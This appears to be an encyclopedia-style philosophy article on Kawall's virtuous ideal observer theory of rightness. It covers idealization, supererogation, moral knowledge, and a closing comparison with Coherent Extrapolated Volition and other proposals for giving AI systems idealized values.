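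*Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* answers with two characters. Brandi wants saints to approve of her because saints are popular and she would love Schweitzer to think she is cool. Alicia wants to do what is right, and seeks the moral approval of people like Schweitzer and the Buddha only because she thinks their approval constitutes rightness. She would stop if she came to think otherwise. Kawall finds nothing cynical in Alicia's motive. He notes that many religious people identify what is right with what God wills, and he doubts that anyone would call Martin Luther King's motives shallow.

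Alicia does seem to have the motive of duty. The worry that she should not be thinking of Schweitzer at all if she came across the drowning woman applies equally to duty, since a kind person would usually be thinking about the woman. Kawall also suspects that Zangwill's argument would rule out every account of rightness. If learning that rightness consists in approval would spoil the wish to do right, then learning that it was some special non-natural property might spoil it too.

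Zangwill allows that people want their actions to *deserve* approval. Ben-Moshe explains that Adam Smith made a similar distinction: people come to want to be worthy of praise as well as to receive it. But Kawall tentatively agrees with Zangwill that it is empty to define rightness as whatever warrants approval, because whatever warrants the approval would be the real explanation of why the action is right. He tries to capture deserved approval by describing the judge and her circumstances. For example, the comedian John Cleese has an excellent sense of humour. If he finds a joke funny when he is sober, is under no threat and understands all the references, we have no grounds for faulting his judgement. On a theory of this kind, the joke is funny because he would find it so. Kawall does not endorse that exact account of humour, but he thinks a virtuous observer's approval can set a standard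 in the same way.

### Why idealize?

If Cleese's laughter is what makes a joke funny, a critic can ask why he has to be sober and get the references. David Enoch raised this question against all theories of this type in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it. Enoch compares idealization to looking after a watch. You change the battery because there is a correct time and you want the watch to show it. If the watch's reading made it that time, you would have no such reason, since "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". Similarly, improving an observer makes obvious sense if she is detecting what is right, but needs another justification if her response makes it right.

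Enoch thinks that giving the answers we want is not enough to justify idealization, because many theories could be adjusted to do that. He thinks people trust their own reactions more when they are well informed because common sense treats values as independent of us and informed reactions as better evidence of them, so this trust doesn't justify idealization either. He makes an exception for a theorist who openly proposes to revise common sense on this point.

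Kawall's 2002 explanation of his conditions is open to this challenge. He requires full information because "when agents lack crucial information they can make mistakes", and he rejects the behaviour of impaired people as a guide to right behaviour. If the observer's response constitutes rightness, Kawall cannot explain these conditions by saying that they help her avoid mistakes about what is right. Ben-Moshe makes the related point that defining the conditions as those under which observers get the right results would be circular.

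Sobel justifies idealizing without treating the observer as a detector. His example is a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, without believing that she has a correct favourite apart from her own liking. They want her to respond to what each flavour is really like. A desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, for the thing as the person imagines it. Jurjako (2017), in *Normative Reasons*, also argues against Enoch that colours may depend on our responses and still leave room for idealizing the observer. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

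Sobel was defending theories of a person's own good, so applying his answer to Kawall's observer extends it to a new subject. It works well for full information. Someone who approves of Oedipus's marriage without knowing that the bride is his mother approves of a marriage that did not take place. It also covers most impairments. A hallucinating observer responds to things that are not there, and one who knows that ten thousand people will die if she approves responds to the threat rather than to the act. It works less well for a drug that makes the observer aggressive without changing her beliefs, because she would cheer a fistfight while seeing it exactly as it was.

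The reason for requiring full information does not justify requiring virtue. A sadist can understand exactly what it is like for a puppy to suffer, and approve. Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be in theories of a person's good, and the same seems true here. Information gives the observer an accurate view of the action, while virtue determines how she responds to it. Sobel remarks that full information would be a poor choice for anyone trying to rig a theory, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Kawall cannot say this about virtue, since he argues for a virtuous observer partly by pointing out that Firth's observer might be sadistic.

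Kawall has an answer that is unavailable to theorists who begin with people's actual desires. Enoch says these theorists start from actual responses and idealize only when those responses give bad results. Kawall starts from good character, so he never gave the sadist's approval any authority that he must now take away. But this justifies requiring the observer to be virtuous only if good character matters for some reason besides leading people to approve of the right actions.

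## Could we know what such observers would judge, and could an AI be built to follow them?

Under Kawall's 2002 definition, an action is right if and only if "an" observer with the required traits would deem it right. The ambiguity of "an" matters only if such observers disagree. If one observer's approval is enough, an action can be right even though most virtuous observers condemn it. If every observer must approve, there may be situations in which nothing a person could do is right. Full information doesn't guarantee agreement, because observers of different character may know all the same facts and still reach different verdicts.

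Kawall expects virtuous ideal observers to differ in some of their judgments. In *Virtue Theory, Ideal Observers, and the Supererogatory* (2009), he argues that there are several ways of leading a good life. Some virtuous people value benevolence slightly above honesty and others do the reverse, and he doubts that St Francis, Gandhi and Schweitzer would agree about every case even if they knew everything. He thinks we could get a single right answer in these cases only by arbitrarily making one set of moral ideals the standard for everyone, so he would reject the suggestion that such an answer exists and we just have trouble finding it.

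### Actions beyond duty

The 2009 paper is mainly about supererogatory actions, which are morally good but go beyond what morality requires. The qualified-agent account has trouble with these actions. If only what a virtuous agent would do is right, and Gandhi was a virtuous agent, then the rest of us have to live like Gandhi merely to avoid acting wrongly. We also can't call everything a virtuous agent does supererogatory, because virtuous agents repay loans and go to bed when they are tired. Lowering the standard from saints to ordinary decent people would make it permissible to give others severe electric shocks, because many apparently decent people were willing to do so in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

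Kawall's solution is to consult many observers. As in his 2014 version, an action is required if and only if they would all deem it required. It is supererogatory to the extent that they would deem it supererogatory, and "universally" supererogatory if they all would. Roughly, an observer deems an action supererogatory when she wants the agent to do it but does not want anyone to blame or punish the agent for not doing it.

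Suppose a man can save twenty strangers by giving up his life. Suppose also, for illustration, that there are only ten virtuous ideal observers, and that seven deem the sacrifice supererogatory while three deem it required. The sacrifice is then not required, because the ten are not unanimous, and it is supererogatory to a degree of seven tenths. If two million lives were at stake, nine of the ten might deem the sacrifice required, but it would still not be required, because one observer would disagree.

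The fraction measures agreement among the observers, not how far the action goes beyond duty, which Kawall treats as a separate scale. Giving away 55 per cent of your salary may go further beyond duty than giving 50 per cent, but giving 80 per cent may be foolish. The fraction also doesn't depend on what the dissenters think. If the other three observers judged the man's sacrifice wrong instead of required, it would be supererogatory to the same degree.

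A bigger problem is that the observers are hypothetical, and there may be infinitely many possible ones. Suppose they differ only in the weight, *w*, that they give to strangers' lives, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that an observer judges the sacrifice to be required when *w* is above 0.7 and supererogatory otherwise. If the observers are spread evenly along this scale, 70 per cent of them judge the sacrifice supererogatory. But we could equally well measure this trait by *w* squared, which moves the threshold to 0.49. If the observers are spread evenly along the new scale, only 49 per cent judge the sacrifice supererogatory, even though the verdict for each value of *w* is the same as before. Kawall does not say how to count the observers, and it is hard to see what would make one way of counting correct.

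If Kawall counted only idealized versions of virtuous people who have actually lived, the degree to which an action went beyond duty would depend on how many people like St Francis happened to have lived. It would be better to give up the fractions and only compare actions. One action is more supererogatory than another if every observer who deems the second supererogatory also deems the first supererogatory, and some others deem only the first supererogatory. Dying to save one stranger would then be more supererogatory than dying to save twenty. Many pairs of actions would have no ranking, but this seems a small loss.

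The definition of a required action does not need fractions, since "all" makes sense even for an infinite group. But with so many possible observers, there may be a dissenter about every action, in which case nothing is required. Kawall replies that virtuous observers share a core of morality. He finds it hard to imagine one who thinks that refraining from killing someone out of spite goes beyond duty. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, described this kind of position as intermediate between objectivism and relativism, because it holds that only some moral questions have an objectively correct answer. The more kinds of character Kawall counts as virtuous, the smaller the shared core will be, so his lack of an account of the virtues matters here too.

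### Saints who say they only did their duty

The villagers of Le Chambon in France, who sheltered Jews during the Second World War, thought they were only doing what they had to do. Most other people think they did much more than they had to. Susan Hale pointed out that it would be strange if saints, of all people, were mistaken about the moral status of their own actions.

Kawall answers that an idealized version of the saint is one of the observers. If this idealized saint would still deem the action required, it is not universally supererogatory, and the actual saint is right to that extent. Her only mistake is thinking it absolutely required. This is a neat compromise, but it means that a fully informed, unimpaired and virtuous judge can deem an action required when it isn't. Kawall can avoid saying that such a judge is in error if her verdict is an attitude, such as wanting people to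 be blamed for not acting, rather than a belief about what all the observers think.

Kawall denies that everyone can ignore supererogatory actions with a clear conscience, as David Heyd's view that people are free to omit them without guilt might seem to imply. Someone who has committed herself to living as St Francis would approve can reasonably be ashamed when she falls short, even though nobody else can demand that she live that way. Kawall applies this to Gandhi, who sternly reproached his followers when they failed to meet his standards. He thinks followers who were capable of meeting them should feel shame. Those who had not yet developed the necessary virtues should feel only disappointment, and try harder. Those who never could develop them should perhaps choose a more realistic ideal, like an athlete who lacks the build for a professional league.

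### Can ordinary people know the verdicts?

A moral standard based on ideal observers is of little use if nobody can tell what they would judge. Kawall addresses this problem in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), where he defends even theories that make the observer omniscient. He quotes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's explanation of why Hume would not have wanted such an observer. According to Sayre-McCord, we lack both the knowledge and the psychological capacity to take up her position, and we cannot anticipate her reactions because she would consider every subtle and distant effect of a person's character. People who sincerely tried to work out her verdict would reach different answers, so they would still lack a common standard. Linda Zagzebski similarly argued that we can guess an ideal observer's response only as far as we can imagine being in her place, and that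 omniscience is much harder to imagine than impartiality.

Kawall replies that we don't need to occupy the observer's standpoint to predict its verdict, just as we don't need to echolocate to predict how a bat will react. Nor do we have to deliberate by imagining the observer, because the theory is a standard, not a decision procedure. Marilyn Friedman recommended talking to other people to discover one's own prejudices, as an alternative to appealing to ideal observers. Kawall sees no reason why someone who accepts an ideal observer theory shouldn't do the same.

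Kawall also rejects the demand for certainty. Most epistemologists accept that people can know things by methods that are reliable but sometimes fail. Most also deny that knowing something requires knowing that you know it, since that would require an endless series of further knowledge. Kawall thinks a well-informed person of good character can usually predict the observers' reactions reliably and give reasons for the prediction, such as that an action is torture.

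An omniscient observer might conceivably base its judgment of a white lie on the weather on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri. Kawall compares this possibility to that of an evil demon deceiving us about everything, and thinks we need some reason to take it seriously. Virtuous people give us evidence against it. Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933, knew a great deal about poverty and devoted her life to relieving it, apparently without ever considering the motions of comets. Kawall argues that if a well-informed and virtuous person approved of such work, virtuous ideal observers probably would too, and anyone who thinks more information would reverse her approval should explain why.

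These replies succeed against the claim that we can know nothing about the verdicts, but they are less successful against the complaint about a common standard. We can check a prediction about a bat by watching the bat, but nobody can watch an ideal observer. If two thoughtful people predict different verdicts, one may be reliable and so have knowledge, yet neither can show the other which one it is. Giving both people the same information and exposing their biases, as Kawall recommends, will settle some disputes, but not those that come from a difference in character.

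His 2009 definitions also change what Day's example can prove. If an action is permissible whenever at least one virtuous observer would permit it, as he proposed in 2014, then Day's approval is strong evidence that an action is permissible but weak evidence that it is required, because a requirement needs the agreement of every virtuous observer, including those less demanding than she was.

Kawall concedes that some consequences and motives are hidden from everyone, and that we will then get the verdict wrong. He thinks this reflects human limitations and is not typical of everyday life. But the village doctor whose treatment harms a hundred patients shows how much a hidden fact can matter, and nobody knows how often ordinary actions have large effects that no one traces back to them. Kawall points out that utilitarians have the same problem. Theirs is probably worse, since a virtuous observer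 may care about honesty or loyalty as well as consequences. Someone who gets the verdict wrong because of hidden facts may still be morally justified and free of blame. People can also act rightly without knowing the verdict, like a father who runs into a burning house to save his child without thinking about ideal observers.

On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume preferred a "general point of view", from which we judge a person's character by how it tends to affect those around him. Kawall doubts that this point of view is easier to reach than an ideal observer's. We would have to know the person's real motives and decide who counts as being around him, which could be a family or, for a politician, a whole nation. Two people could also disagree about which of them had reached it.

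Ben-Moshe says he is sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions, and of what they imply for the observer's authority and power to motivate, but he does not argue against them. He worries that an observer like Firth's is so remote from human sensibilities that it is unclear why its decisions should bind us. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, which people construct gradually by seeing themselves through others' eyes and correcting for ignorance and self-interest. This spectator may at first share its society's prejudices. Ben-Moshe thinks sympathy with excluded people can correct these prejudices, and gives the example of John Newton, the slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist.

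Ben-Moshe explains better than Kawall how someone might come to judge well. But the difference in how easily we could know the observer's judgments is smaller than it looks, because Ben-Moshe concedes that complicated political decisions may need more information than any human can handle.

### Idealized values for an AI

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, in this sense he wants box B. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treats CEV as the main example of indirect normativity, giving an AI a process for working out what is valuable instead of a list of values. He counts ideal observer theories among CEV's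 antecedents, but adds that CEV need not be a moral theory. One can use it to approximate whatever is valuable without holding that our extrapolated wishes make anything valuable.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2013) draws a similar contrast between building an AI and theories on which your good is whatever an improved version of you would advise. Those theories have to give the right answer in every case, whereas an AI only needs a reasonably accurate method. The same contrast presumably applies to Kawall's observers. An AI could use them as a guide even if they merely detect what is right, and Enoch's question about why to idealize them would then be easy to answer.

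None of these writers applies Kawall's account to AI, so any comparison with CEV is an inference. Giubilini and Savulescu's *The artificial moral advisor* bases an AI on Firth's ideal observer rather than Kawall's, and adjusts it to take account of the user's own principles.

CEV idealizes the wishes people already have, while Kawall starts with a virtuous judge. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but CEV would discard the wish because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. A contented sadist might never repudiate his cruelty, so CEV would have to rely on other people's opposition to stop him. Kawall's account doesn't depend on what the sadist wants, but someone would have to tell the AI what the virtues are. Yudkowsky wanted to spare programmers that kind of decision, though he admits that they choose the starting point. Kawall's dissertation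 derives the observers' traits from the ideals of psychologically healthy people, which would bring his account closer to CEV.

The AI is supposed to leave a matter open where extrapolated wishes conflict. Yudkowsky takes into account how strong and clear preferences are, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Kawall's definitions ignore strength of feeling, and a split among observers means only that the action is not required. In the case of the man and the twenty strangers, that would not settle whether an AI should encourage him.

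*Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticises CEV for treating disagreement as noise that idealization should filter out, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Kawall's 2009 account is less open to this criticism, since his observers still disagree when they know everything. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would set minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even idealized wishes could not override, so an AI could not deceive people for their own good. Kawall's observers are honest, but those who put benevolence first might approve of a kind lie that these standards would forbid.
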